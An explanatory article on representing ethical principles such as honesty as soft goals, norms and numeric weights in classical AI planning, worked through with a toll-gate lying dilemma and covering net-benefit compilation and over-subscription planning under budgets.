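# Ethical principles as preferences in classical AI planning: soft goals, over-subscription planning and numeric weights

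## Planning problems and the ethical principles at issue

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out a course of action in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In classical planning, the simplest form, a single agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings and its actions always have the expected effects.

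Such a problem does not distinguish decent ways of reaching the goal from indecent ones. If a lie opens a gate, lying is an action like any other. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into the decisions of machines, have therefore looked for ways to make planners respect ethical principles. Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru observed in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP* that most of these approaches translate ethical constraints into utilities or preferences, which are numbers or rankings that make some plans better than others. This is attractive largely because planners that handle preferences already exist, but it is less clear whether the translation preserves the principle.

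### States, actions and plans

The hospital dilemma is a small problem that contains all the parts of a classical planning problem. It comes from the talk that Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020) gave under the same title as their paper. An autonomous car has to take its passengers from their house to a hospital as fast as possible. It can take a slow side road or a fast highway with a toll gate, where it must present an identity. The car has to pay a fine if it presents its own identity, A. It can avoid the fine by presenting another identity, B, but then it has lied.

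A planner represents a situation, or state, as a set of facts. Five variables are enough here, and the first is the car's position (house, side road, toll gate, highway or hospital). The other four are true or false and record whether the barrier is open, whether the car has a fine, whether it has lied and whether it has taken the highway. In the initial state, the car is at the house and the other four variables are false.

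Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the car can use it, and effects, which are the only facts it changes. The car can present identity A only when it is at the toll gate and the barrier is closed. Doing so opens the barrier and gives the car a fine. Presenting identity B has the same preconditions and also opens the barrier, but it makes "lied" true and leaves "fine" false. The other five actions are driving actions, and the one that leads from the gate onto the highway requires an open barrier.

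The problem's only hard goal, a condition that every valid plan must achieve, is that the car is at the hospital. A plan is a sequence of actions that the car can carry out from the initial state to reach a state where all hard goals hold. There are exactly three plans. The car can drive to the side road and on to the hospital, it can drive to the gate, present A and take the highway, or it can do the same with B. No action leads back to an earlier place, so no plan includes a detour.

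Many planning problems also have action costs, which are non-negative numbers added to a plan's total each time it uses an action. An optimal plan has the lowest total cost. Jedwabny and colleagues gave no costs, and in that case the usual convention is to give each action a cost of 1. The side road then costs 2 and each highway plan costs 4, so a planner that minimises cost would choose the route described as slow in the story. A modeller could fix this by using travel time in minutes as the cost, but the two highway plans would still tie because the honest car and the lying car drive the same distance.

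Classical planning depends on strong assumptions. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) lists them: a finite, static world with one actor, no simultaneous actions, no explicit time, no uncertainty about what an action does, and full observation of the current state. Together, they allow a planner to compute all of a plan's effects before the first action. Most real environments violate these assumptions, but Nau considers the resulting errors acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) note in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems* that the advantage of such models is that they are relatively easy to construct and use.

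Nau's second condition is the awkward one for ethical questions, because severe consequences often make a choice a moral matter. In the toll model, the false identity always works and nobody discovers it later. The model therefore leaves out what happens when lies are discovered, which may be part of why a person thinks lying is wrong.

### The model and the planner

Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL model consists of a domain file, which defines the kinds of objects, their possible properties and the actions, and a problem file, which defines one scenario with its initial state and goal. Any standard-compliant planner can process both files, so users can change the planner without changing the model. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) calls this independence a key advantage of PDDL. The language dates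 from 1998, when it made the first International Planning Competition possible. Planning.Wiki's *The AI Planning & PDDL Wiki* lists several later versions, the third of which added preferences.

Fast Downward is a well-known planner of this general kind. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes its three phases. The first translates the PDDL input, replacing groups of true-or-false facts, such as "the car is at the house" and "the car is at the gate", with single variables that have several values, like the position variable in the hospital dilemma. The second phase works out how each variable can change and which variables depend on which others. In the toll problem, it would find that the car's position depends on the barrier. The third phase searches forward from the initial state through the states that actions can produce. It uses a heuristic, an estimate of how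 far a state is from the goal, to choose which states to try first.

The estimate matters because the number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. Helmert shows that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Planners have nonetheless become much better at it. For *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from the competitions of 1998 to 2023 on modern hardware, with 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory for each problem. The best 1998 planner solved 42 problems, the 2004 version of Fast Downward solved 379, and the best 2023 planner solved 953.

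These figures count problems for which a planner found any plan. Lequen and colleagues removed action costs from the benchmarks so that the older planners could take part, and the version of Fast Downward that Helmert describes won a competition track that did not require optimal plans. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to express ethics through numbers, because a penalty for lying may not affect the result if the planner stops at the first plan it finds. The penalty is reliable only when the planner proves that no better-scoring plan exists, which is harder than the task on which Lequen and colleagues measured progress.

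Because the planner is general, any ethical principles a plan should respect have to be written into the model. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025), a prototype from the University of New South Wales, is a recent example. The user supplies PDDL files and some high-level principles, such as beneficence or privacy. A language model drafts specific ethical rules, the user corrects them and grades the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5, and the system converts the result into ordinary PDDL with action costs. Fast Downward then solves it like any other problem. The user sees the new plan beside the one the same planner produces without the rules.

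### Scoring the three plans

Jedwabny and colleagues added two things to the hospital dilemma. The first is a utility function, which assigns a number to each fact: 10 for being at the hospital, 5 for having taken the highway, -6 for having a fine, -2 for having lied and 0 for all other facts. A plan's value is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in its last state.

| Plan | Facts that count in the last state | Total | Lies? |
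|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, false identity | hospital 10, highway 5, lie -2 | 13 | yes |
| Side road | hospital 10 | 10 | no |
| Highway, own identity | hospital 10, highway 5, fine -6 | 9 | no |

On these numbers the car should lie. The passengers get the fast road, and the lie costs less than the fine it avoids.

The second addition is a set of norms. A norm is an obligation or a prohibition, together with the facts it concerns. The example has one norm, which prohibits "lied" from being true. It excludes the plan worth 13, and would do so whatever the plan's total. The best remaining plan is the side road, which scores one point more than the honest highway plan.

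The rule against lying is easy to check because no action makes "lied" false again, so the last state still shows whether the car lied at the gate. Jedwabny and colleagues also mention, as an illustration, a prohibition on being on the side road. The car has left the side road by the time it reaches the hospital, so this violation can only be detected by looking at the states in the middle of the plan. If a modeller added this norm to the rule against lying, only the honest highway plan would remain, which has the lowest total of the three.

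### Outcomes, acts and harms

The conflict between the total and the norm reflects an old disagreement in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties depend only on consequences. A consequentialist who accepts the four utilities will choose the lie.

Even here the modeller must decide, for example, whether a lie counts as a consequence. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) allows utilities on actions as well as on facts, because some ethical principles treat actions as good or bad in themselves. But its consequentialist value of a plan adds up only the utilities of the facts in the final state. If the -2 were attached to the action of presenting a false identity, and the model had no fact "lied", the sum would leave out the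 -2 and the lying plan would be worth 15.

Another decision is whether to compare single actions or whole plans. Jedwabny and colleagues call an action permitted if no other action available in the same state has better effects. In the hospital dilemma, driving from the house to the side road and driving from the house to the gate both have effects worth 0, so the car may do either. At the gate, giving the false identity (-2) has better effects than giving the true one (-6), so honesty is forbidden. The test therefore allows both the side road and the lie. It cannot rank a plan worth 13 above one worth 10, because it never adds up the effects of a whole plan.

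Deontological theories also concern which choices morality requires, forbids or permits, but their defenders oppose consequentialists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) entry. They can hold that an act such as lying is wrong even when it leads to the better outcome. In the simple version that *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives for plans, a plan must contain no intrinsically bad action. If lying is such an action, the side road and the honest highway both satisfy the rule, and Jedwabny and colleagues use the utilities to choose between them.

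Obeying the rule loses three points, and deontologists expect losses of this sort. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use the term "constraints" for moral restrictions that may require an agent not to maximise the good. They add that some deontologists accept no exceptions to these constraints, while others think that an agent may override one, especially to avoid a catastrophe. This disagreement would matter if the passenger in the car were dying. Zhong and colleagues similarly suggest that urgent medical need may justify an unauthorised shortcut that a leisure trip would not.

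A third approach is to avoid harm, judging each plan only by the bad things it brings about and giving no credit for benefits. If the negative utilities in the example stand for harms, the side road causes none, the lie comes next at -2 and the honest highway is worst at -6. The side road is also best under the rule against lying, but the order of the other two plans is reversed. It is reasonable to doubt that a fine is a harm in the relevant sense, but the utilities can't settle the question.

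A rule against lying excludes the lie whatever the other utilities are, but a penalty for lying may need to be reset when they change. In Jedwabny and colleagues' example, if the lie were worth -6, the lying plan would total 9 and the planner would choose the side road without any norm. But if the passengers were in more of a hurry and the modeller raised the value of the highway from 5 to 10, the lying plan would total 14, level with the honest highway and ahead of the side road.

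Jedwabny and colleagues asked what makes ethical planning technically different from ordinary planning with preferences, and hypothesized that it critically needs explanation. The hospital dilemma suggests that the difficulty may begin earlier, with the preferences themselves. How do planners weigh optional goals against one another and against the cost of reaching them? When a principle is written as a set of these goals and penalties, does it still permit and forbid the same plans? And what do people leave out when they write a value such as honesty as a number?

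## Soft goals and net benefit

A soft goal is an optional goal. Planners need soft goals when one plan can't sensibly achieve every goal, because the goals contradict each other, time or fuel runs short, or a goal costs more than it is worth. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) gives the example of a truck with three packages and four possible places to deliver them. A delivery to place E is worth 100, but driving straight there costs 120, so going only to E has a net benefit of −20, which is worse than not moving. A delivery to C is also worth 100 and costs 90. From C the truck can drive on to D for another 200 and make a delivery worth 300. The trip to C and D earns 400 and costs 290, for a net benefit of 110.

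The planner has to decide which goals to pursue as well as how to reach them, and it can't safely choose the goals before working out which ones it can reach together. If it chose all four deliveries as hard goals, it would find no plan, because there are only three packages.

Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, give the standard definition. They take a classical planning problem in which every action has a non-negative cost, and assign a positive weight to some of the facts. These facts are the soft goals. The score of a plan π is

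U(π) = Σ u(p) − c(π),

where the sum runs over the soft goals p that are true in the plan's last state, u(p) is the weight of p, and c(π) is the plan's cost. This score is the net benefit, and net-benefit planning looks for the plan with the highest one. The 2008 International Planning Competition had a separate track for it. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) still defines a soft goal as any fact with a positive utility, although it places a limit on the plan's cost instead of subtracting the cost from the score.

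A valid plan must still achieve every hard goal. If a problem has no hard goals, the empty plan is valid and has zero cost, so the best net benefit is never below zero. If there are hard goals, even the best plan may have a negative net benefit.

PDDL3, the version of the planning language that supports preferences, expresses the same idea with penalties. The modeller names a preference and sets a penalty for violating it, and the planner minimises the total. Benton and colleagues point out that a penalty of 5 for violating a preference is equivalent to a weight of 5 for achieving the goal.

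### The hospital dilemma as a net-benefit problem

Every plan in the hospital dilemma ends at the hospital, so the 10 points for arriving cannot affect the ranking. Having taken the highway, worth 5, can be a soft goal directly. Soft goals need positive weights, so the modeller can replace the penalties for the fine (-6) and the lie (-2) with rewards of 6 for having no fine and 2 for not having lied. Jedwabny and colleagues gave no action costs, so they are all set to 0 here.

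| Plan | Highway (5) | No fine (6) | No lie (2) | Net benefit | Cost after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, false identity | yes | yes | no | 11 | 2 |
| Side road | no | yes | yes | 8 | 5 |
| Highway, own identity | yes | no | yes | 7 | 6 |

Each plan's net benefit is 2 points below its original total of 13, 10 or 9, because it loses the 10 points for the hospital and gains 8 from the reversed penalties. The plan with the lie still scores highest, by 3 points.

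Action costs could change that, because the formula subtracts them from the weights. If every action cost 2, the side road, which takes two actions, would score 4, and the lying plan, which takes four, would score 3. The car would then be honest, even though the modeller had not changed the weight of honesty. Net-benefit planning therefore needs a common unit for honesty and driving. Planning under a fixed budget avoids that comparison.

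Rewarding the absence of something bad also rewards inaction. If the car stays at the house, it neither lies nor receives a fine, so without the hard goal it would earn 8 points, the same as on the side road.

### Collecting and forgoing

Keyder and Geffner's compilation turns a problem with soft goals into one with only hard goals and action costs, which any planner that handles costs can solve. Simply making the soft goals hard would leave the car with no valid plan, because each of the three plans in the table misses one of them.

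The compilation adds a dummy fact p′ for every soft goal p. The dummy fact is false at the start and is a hard goal, so every plan has to make it true. Two actions can do this: collect(p), which requires p to be true and has zero cost, and forgo(p), which requires p to be false and has a cost equal to the weight of p. In the hospital problem, the cost of forgoing a soft goal is 5 for the highway, 2 for honesty and 6 for the absence of a fine.

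These actions must come after all the others. The car has not yet lied when it is at the house, and if it could collect for honesty there, it could then drive to the gate and lie without penalty. Keyder and Geffner prevent this by dividing the plan into two phases. The original actions work only in "normal mode", and the collect and forgo actions only in "end mode". A zero-cost action called end switches from normal mode to end mode, and no action switches back, so all the driving is over before the planner collects or forgoes any soft goal.

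The compiled lying plan has eight steps. The car drives to the gate, presents identity B, drives onto the highway and drives to the hospital. The planner then applies the end action, collects for the highway, collects for the absence of a fine and forgoes honesty. The total cost is 2. The planner cannot both collect and forgo the same goal, because both actions require that goal's dummy fact to be false and make it true.

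The three settling actions could come in any of six orders, all with the same cost. With ten soft goals there would be more than 3.6 million orders for every original plan, and a planner could waste a lot of time on them. Keyder and Geffner therefore fix an arbitrary order in which the planner must settle the soft goals. This leaves exactly one compiled plan for each original plan.

*Discrete Word Embedding for Logical Natural Language Understanding* (2020) also applies the construction outside the planning competitions, to problems in which every goal is soft. It uses a fact called "marked" in place of the dummy fact.

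### Why the ranking stays the same

The proof first matches up the plans of the two problems. Any plan π for the original problem ends in a state where each soft goal is either true or false, so exactly one of the two settling actions is available for each goal. Adding end and the available settling actions to π gives a plan π′ for the compiled problem.

Conversely, removing the end action and everything after it from a compiled plan leaves a valid plan for the original problem. The actions after end change only the dummy facts, so the compiled plan must already have achieved the original hard goals by the time it reaches end.

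The second part compares the numbers. Let S be the sum of the weights of all the soft goals. The end and collect actions are free, so the compiled plan costs as much as the original plan plus the weights of the soft goals it misses. Those missed weights are S minus the weights of the soft goals it achieves. This gives

c(π′) = c(π) + S − Σ u(p) = S − U(π),

where the sum again covers the soft goals that π achieves. S is the same for every plan, so a plan with a higher net benefit always has a cheaper compiled version, and the cheapest compiled plan comes from the best original plan. In the hospital problem S is 13. Subtracting the net benefits of 11, 8 and 7 gives the compiled costs of 2, 5 and 6.

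The conversion to costs preserves the differences between plans as well as their order. Lying was three points better than the side road, and its cost is now three points lower. The conversion does not preserve ratios, which matters for planners that guarantee only a plan within some factor of the lowest cost. A planner that guarantees at most three times the minimum could return any of the three plans, since 6 is three times 2. If the modeller added a soft goal of weight 100 that no plan could achieve, the costs would be 102, 105 and 106. Even a planner that guarantees a cost within 5 per cent of the minimum could then return any of the three, although the car's choice is unchanged.

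### Penalties and combined conditions

Reversing the two penalties in the hospital problem is an instance of a general method. Action costs cannot be negative, so the compiled problem cannot directly reward a plan for avoiding something. Keyder and Geffner replace a penalty on a condition with an equal weight on its negation. With a penalty of 2 for lying, a plan that includes lying scores -2 and one that doesn't scores 0. After the change, they score 0 and 2. Every plan gains 2 points, so the ranking stays the same.

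The condition may also be a formula that combines several facts. Jedwabny and colleagues give lying about one's identity to avoid a fine as an example of something a rule could forbid. A modeller might approximate this by penalising the combination "has lied and has no fine". The soft goal is then the negation, "has not lied, or has a fine".

The compilation then adds a fact that stands for the whole formula, and two free actions that can make it true. One requires that the car has not lied, and the other requires that it has a fine. Both become available after the driving ends and before the planner settles the soft goals. The new fact then works like any other soft goal. If a formula requires several conditions at once, each condition gets its own fact, and another free action combines them. Keyder and Geffner describe this for formulas written as a list of alternatives and for those written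 as a list of requirements. Negating either form produces the other, so the same method handles penalties on formulas.

The formula still omits the purpose of the lie, which the word "to" expresses in the original rule. It covers only whether the car has lied and has no fine, so a car that used a false identity to protect its passengers' privacy, and escaped the fine as a side effect, would incur the same penalty.

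With formulas, plans for the compiled problem also correspond less closely to plans for the original. A planner may skip the zero-cost action that registers a formula as true and then incur the penalty for forgoing it. Percassi, Gerevini and Geffner (2017), in *Improving Plan Quality through Heuristics for Guiding and Pruning the Search*, describe a version of the compilation with a similar property: its forgo action has no precondition, so the planner can forgo a goal it has achieved. An optimal plan never includes such an unnecessary penalty, but a planner that stops early might return a plan that does. The compiled plan's cost would then imply a lower score than the plan really has.

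Soft goals also count only once. If the car passed three gates and lied at each, the fact "lied" would be true at the end and the car would lose two points, the same as for a single lie. PDDL3 offers an alternative, which is to attach preferences to an action's preconditions. Coles and Coles (2011) explain in *LPRPG-P* that the planner loses points for these every time it uses the action while the preferred condition is false. With a preference for presenting its own identity, the car could therefore lose six points over three gates.

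Benton and colleagues compile these preferences by making several versions of the action. In a shopping problem from the 2006 competition, a truck should preferably leave a market only when no goods remain to be loaded there. The driving action has a cost of 100 in the version that includes this condition and 1,000 in the version that omits it. An action with k preferences needs 2^k versions, but Benton and colleagues found that the increase in actions was usually minimal in practice.

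### Experiments on compiled problems

The compiled problem provably has the same best plan as the original, but it may be easier or harder for a planner to solve. Keyder and Geffner tested this on the 180 problems of the competition's track for optimal net-benefit planners, with 30 minutes for each. Gamer, the track's winner, had solved 71 of them with explicit soft goals. HSP*₀, an ordinary optimal planner, solved 78 of the compiled versions.

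Part of that success came from the weakness of HSP*'s own net-benefit version, which computed an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals and solved only 49 problems. Comparing the same planner on both kinds of problem is more informative, and the results were mixed. Mips-XXL solved 55 problems before compilation and 50 after. The ordinary version of Gamer could run on only three of the six groups of problems, because the others contained numeric variables. On those three, it solved 47 compiled problems, against 42 for its net-benefit version, and the whole gain came from the elevator group.

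The advantage was larger for planners that look for good plans without proving them optimal. Keyder and Geffner compared LAMA, a planner that keeps improving its first plan until time runs out, with three planners that have built-in support for soft goals. They report that LAMA found the best plan on 98 of 110 problems, though their figures for the separate groups add up to 97. The best of the other three did so on 34.

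Benton and colleagues had found the opposite. They built two versions of their planner Yochan, one that handled soft goals directly and one that used an earlier form of the compilation. The compiled version found worse plans in three of five groups of problems and did no better in the other two. On the harder planetary rover problems, it found nothing better than the empty plan, which gives up every soft goal.

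They attributed this to the planner's heuristic. The forgo actions offer a short route to every dummy goal, so the heuristic easily steers the search towards plans that give up the soft goals. Keyder and Geffner replied that Yochan's heuristic was a poor guide to costs and that the test had not used the fixed order for settling soft goals. Both explanations are plausible. Neither affects the proof, but both mean that a planner short of time may abandon a soft goal worth achieving. If that goal stands for honesty, the planner may lie to the user even when the weights favour honesty.

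Percassi and colleagues later narrowed this gap by giving LAMA a lower bound on the cost of soft goals already out of reach, so that it could drop any partial plan that could no longer beat the best plan so far. In the hospital problem, once the planner has found the lying plan with its cost of 2, it can drop the side road after the first action, because the highway is then out of reach and forgoing it adds 5 to the cost. On 220 problems with soft goals and no action costs, this pruning led to a better plan in 72 cases and a worse one in 8. On a combined quality score for problems with and without action costs, the best version of LAMA reached 239.7, almost the same as the 239.9 of the best planner that supports soft goals directly.

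### From net benefit to a yes-or-no question

Aghighi and Jonsson (2014), in *Oversubscription Planning*, extend the compilation to remove the costs too. They ask whether any plan has a net benefit of at least K, and build the arithmetic into the planning problem. True-or-false variables form a binary counter that starts at the sum of all the weights. Each action lowers the counter by its cost, and each soft goal that holds at the end raises it by its weight. The hard goal is for the counter to equal its starting value plus K, and zero-cost actions can lower it if it is too high.

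In the hospital problem, the counter starts at 13, so setting K to 9 makes the target 22. The lying plan raises the counter to 24, and the planner can then lower it to 22. The side road reaches only 21 and the honest highway 20, so only the lying plan solves the problem. This would help with planners that stop at the first plan they find, because any plan they find meets the threshold. To prove that lying is the best choice, the planner would also have to show that no plan exists when K is 12. Aghighi and Jonsson left experiments with the method to future work.

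Minimising cost and maximising net benefit are both PSPACE-complete, so in theory they are equally hard. *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* (Aghighi and Bäckström, 2015) compares them with a finer measure that treats the target cost or net benefit separately from the size of the problem. If every action costs at least 1, a plan with a cost of at most 10 has at most ten actions, which limits the search. Requiring a net benefit of at least 10 sets no such limit, because a long, high-cost plan may still reach that target by achieving valuable goals. By this measure, net-benefit planning appears to be substantially harder.

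Keyder and Geffner's compilation does not remove the difference. The finer bounds do not carry over from one problem to the other, and the compilation's end and collect actions have zero cost. Aghighi and Bäckström show that such actions already make cost minimisation much harder by the same measure. They suggest adding a constant to the cost of every action, which makes the search easier but less accurate. With ethical weights, the loss of accuracy can be considerable. Adding 2 to the cost of each action in the compiled hospital problem would raise the eight-step lying plan from 2 to 18 and the six-step side-road plan from 5 to 17, so the car would take the side road instead of lying.

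Researchers have also extended compilation to preferences about the course of a plan. Coles and Coles called this much more complex than the net-benefit case, but the method in Percassi and Gerevini's *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (2019) was highly competitive with planners that support such preferences directly.

### What the weights already decide

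The identity between compiled cost and net benefit holds for any positive weights. If a second modeller made the lie as bad as the fine, the compiled costs would be 5 for the side road and 6 for each highway plan, so the side road would rank first. The compilation reproduces each modeller's ranking exactly, so its accuracy is no reason to prefer one weight to the other. Jedwabny and colleagues introduce utilities as one practical way to define a ranking of consequences, and the modeller has to choose that ranking before compiling the problem.

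The modeller must also choose between a weight and a prohibition before compiling the problem. If honesty is a soft goal, the compiled problem contains an action for forgoing it, and the planner may use that action whenever doing so gives a higher net benefit despite the loss of 2 points. Benton and colleagues say that such actions "grant permission" to waive a goal. If the modeller deleted the forgo action for honesty, collecting would be the only way to reach its dummy goal, and the lying plan would no longer be valid. Keyder and Geffner's proof applies whether honesty is a soft or a hard goal in the original problem, so it cannot be used to determine which of the two matches a person's belief that lying is wrong.

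## Over-subscription planning under a budget

Net-benefit planning subtracts the cost of driving from the value of honesty, so the car in the hospital dilemma may stop lying just because fuel has become more expensive. Over-subscription planning keeps cost and value separate. The planner has a fixed budget for action costs and looks for the plan that achieves the most valuable set of goals within it. The idea comes from space missions, where a vehicle may have limited energy and time.

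### Choosing goals for a Mars rover

Smith (2004), in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, described several NASA planning problems that had more goals than could be achieved. Telescopes such as Hubble receive many more requests than they can carry out, and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more rocks than its time and energy allow. Planning systems at the time required a complete list of goals and failed if they could not achieve all of them.

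When there were too many goals for the budget, mission software usually chose greedily, going through them in order of importance and keeping each one that still fitted. This can work for a satellite that turns quickly between targets, because the resources an observation uses hardly depend on the observations before it. It is less suited to a rover, which has to drive to each target, because the length of the drive depends on where the rover has just been.

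In Smith's example of the difficulty, a rover has 8 units of energy. Driving from its starting point to either of two rocks takes 4 units, and driving between the rocks takes 2. A photograph takes 1 at either rock, and a sample from the first rock takes 3. The rover can photograph both rocks with exactly 8 units (4 + 1 + 2 + 1) by driving directly from one to the other. Planners could already estimate the energy needed for each goal quickly by working forward from the initial state and adding up the energy used by the actions that lead to it. These estimates are 5 for each photograph and 7 for the sample. Because each estimate includes the drive from the start, any two add up to more than 8, and the rover seems to have enough energy for only one experiment.

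Smith therefore used the estimates only for the experiments and handled the driving separately, as an orienteering problem. This is a variant of the travelling salesman problem in which each city offers a prize and the salesman tries to collect as much as possible on a fixed amount of fuel. Each rock becomes a city, and each experiment becomes an extra city with a prize, joined to its rock by a road that uses as many resources as the experiment. The solution suggests which experiments to do and in what order. A planner then works out the detailed steps for one goal at a time, until the resources run out or it can achieve none of the remaining goals.

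The detailed planning is necessary because the orienteering problem omits some interactions between experiments. For instance, the rover must extend its arm both to sample a rock and to photograph it, so a plan that does both can share that step. Other omissions matter more. If an instrument takes a lot of energy to warm up but little to keep warm, the rover should do the experiments that use it one after another. Smith addressed this by making each city a combination of a place and an instrument setting. Each further attribute added to the cities multiplies their number, so the method works only if few attributes need to be included. Smith proposed an automatic test for finding these attributes but had not yet implemented it.

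In preliminary experiments with 10 to 100 randomly placed rocks, the method improved plan quality by an average of 10 to 30 per cent over greedy selection. The advantage was greatest when the goals were widely scattered and disappeared when the rover had plenty of energy.

Ethical goals can share costs in the same way. A hospital robot that should ask before entering each of three rooms might be able to ask one nurse about all of them. The cost of asking about one room then depends on the rest of the plan, and a planner that estimates the cost of each request separately may skip requests that would have fit within the budget.

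### One name for several problems

*Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel, Nigenda et al., 2004) introduced "partial satisfaction planning", the other common name for over-subscription planning. It describes a range of problems in which a plan achieves only some of the goals, and concentrates on net benefit. One of its three planners uses integer programming and the other two use heuristics. The heuristic planners found plans of comparable quality to those of the integer programming planner in a small fraction of the time.

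Benton and colleagues regarded "over-subscription" and "partial satisfaction" as different perspectives on one problem. The first name emphasises that the planner cannot achieve everything, and the second that achieving everything may not be worth the cost. Aghighi and Jonsson used "oversubscription" more loosely, since the two problems they analysed under that name, net benefit and achieving as many goals as possible, have no budget.

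In *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search*, Domshlak and Mirkis (2015) classified planning problems by whether cost and value are each a preference or a strict requirement.

| | Lower cost is better | Cost must stay within a limit |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan must achieve all goals** | classical planning | cost-bounded planning |
| **More valuable goals are better** | net-benefit planning | over-subscription planning |

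Over-subscription planning is thus the mirror image of classical planning, which fixes the goals and minimises the cost. With a budget b, the score of a plan π is

Σ u(p) if c(π) ≤ b, and −∞ otherwise,

where the sum again adds the weights of the soft goals that π achieves. The score of −∞ rules out any plan that exceeds the budget, however valuable its goals. For plans within the budget, cost does not affect the score at all.

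### An exchange rate or a budget

Suppose a hospital robot has two soft goals. Delivering medicine has a weight of 8 and takes 6 minutes. Asking before entering the patient's room has a weight of 3 and takes 4 minutes. In the model, the robot can do either without the other.

| Plan | Value | Minutes | Net benefit | Net benefit with costs halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and deliver | 11 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
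| Deliver only | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Ask only | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net-benefit planner drops the courtesy of asking because it adds 3 points and subtracts 4. A planner with a time budget keeps it if the budget is 10 minutes but drops it if the budget is 9.

In the last column, the modeller measures time in two-minute blocks. The costs become 3 and 2, and the net-benefit planner now asks before entering, although nothing in the hospital has changed. Under a budget, the change of unit makes no difference as long as the modeller converts the budget too. A ten-minute budget becomes five blocks, which is still enough for both tasks, and a nine-minute budget becomes four and a half, which is still too few.

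A net-benefit planner maximises value minus λ times cost, where λ is an exchange rate in points per minute. For the robot, gaining 3 points is worth 4 minutes only if 3 is greater than 4λ, so λ must be below 0.75. The original table sets λ at 1, and the change of unit lowers it to 0.5. A careful modeller would also convert the weights to keep the rate the same, but there is always some rate, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Katz and Mirkis (2016) say in *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* that net-benefit planning assumes that values and costs are comparable, while over-subscription planning does not.

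A budget can also lead to choices that no exchange rate would produce. With a budget of 5 minutes, the robot has too little time to deliver the medicine, so the best plan is to ask for permission to enter and then deliver nothing. A net-benefit planner would prefer this plan to delivering without asking only if a minute were worth more than 2.5 points, but at that rate asking would not be worth its 4 minutes either. The modeller can prevent this by making the delivery a hard goal, but then the robot has no valid plan when the budget is under 6 minutes.

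Over-subscription planning assigns no value to unused budget, so a robot with 10 minutes would still spend 4 of them asking if the weight of asking were 0.01 instead of 3. The robot therefore performs minor courtesies when it has plenty of time, but it will also use up somebody's time for almost no benefit.

In the hospital dilemma, a budget replaces the accidental link between fuel and honesty with one between the budget and honesty. If each action costs 2, the side road costs 4 and the highway plans cost 8. With a budget of at least 8, the car lies, because the lying plan achieves the most valuable soft goals. It is honest with a budget between 4 and 7 because the highway plans, in which it would have lied, exceed the budget.

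### Searching within a budget

The collect-and-forgo compilation turns net-benefit planning into a search for one lowest-cost plan. Domshlak and Mirkis explain that a budget seems to rule this out, because the planner has to find the lowest-cost way to reach every state that has some value, discard the states it cannot reach within the budget, and choose the most valuable of the rest.

They used branch-and-bound search, which keeps the best plan found so far and abandons any partial plan that cannot lead to a better one. To do this safely, the planner needs an estimate that is never lower than the value still within reach. Abstraction can provide such an estimate by ignoring some of the problem's details.

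In their example, a truck at place A can drive to B and then to C. Two packages are at B, and delivering each to C earns 1 point. Driving one stage, loading a package and unloading a package each cost 1, and the budget is 4. Delivering one package costs exactly 4, while delivering both would cost 6. A planner could form two abstractions, each ignoring one package. At the start, each abstract problem allows a delivery, so the combined estimate is 2, which is too high but safe. After the truck has driven to B and loaded the first package, 2 units of the budget remain. Delivering the first package takes 2 more units, but delivering the second would take 3, so the estimate falls to 1. If the planner has already found a plan worth 1, it can abandon this one.

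Domshlak and Mirkis's program was, as far as they knew, the first general-purpose solver for optimal over-subscription planning. It came more than ten years after Smith's paper. Katz and Mirkis report that an early version of the abstraction method sometimes reduced the search by a factor of about a thousand.

In *Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions*, Katz, Keyder and colleagues (2019) reuse more of the methods from classical planning by giving every action two costs. The primary cost represents lost value, which the planner minimises. The secondary cost is the action's original cost, and its total must stay within the budget. In one version, the planner collects or forgoes each soft goal at the end of the plan. For the hospital robot, asking and delivering then has a primary cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 10, while delivering without asking has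 a primary cost of 3 and a secondary cost of 6. With a budget of 9, the planner chooses to deliver without asking.

The other version needs no extra actions. The primary cost of an action is the value of the state before it minus the value of the state after it, so delivering the medicine costs −8 and asking costs −3. Over a whole plan, the intermediate values cancel out, so the total cost is the value of the first state minus the value of the last. The plan with the lowest total cost therefore ends in the most valuable state. However, many search methods cannot handle negative costs. Katz and colleagues proved that both versions have the same optimal plans as the original problem, apart from the added collect and forgo steps. Their definition also allows several secondary costs, each with its own limit, so a modeller could limit time and battery charge separately without deciding how many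 minutes a unit of charge is worth.

Katz and colleagues first tested the new heuristics on problems built from past planning competitions, with budgets of 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the lowest known cost of achieving all the original goals. A blind search, which always assumes that the maximum value can still be achieved, solved more problems than any of the new heuristics at every budget. At 25 per cent, it solved 1,190, against 1,139 for the best heuristic.

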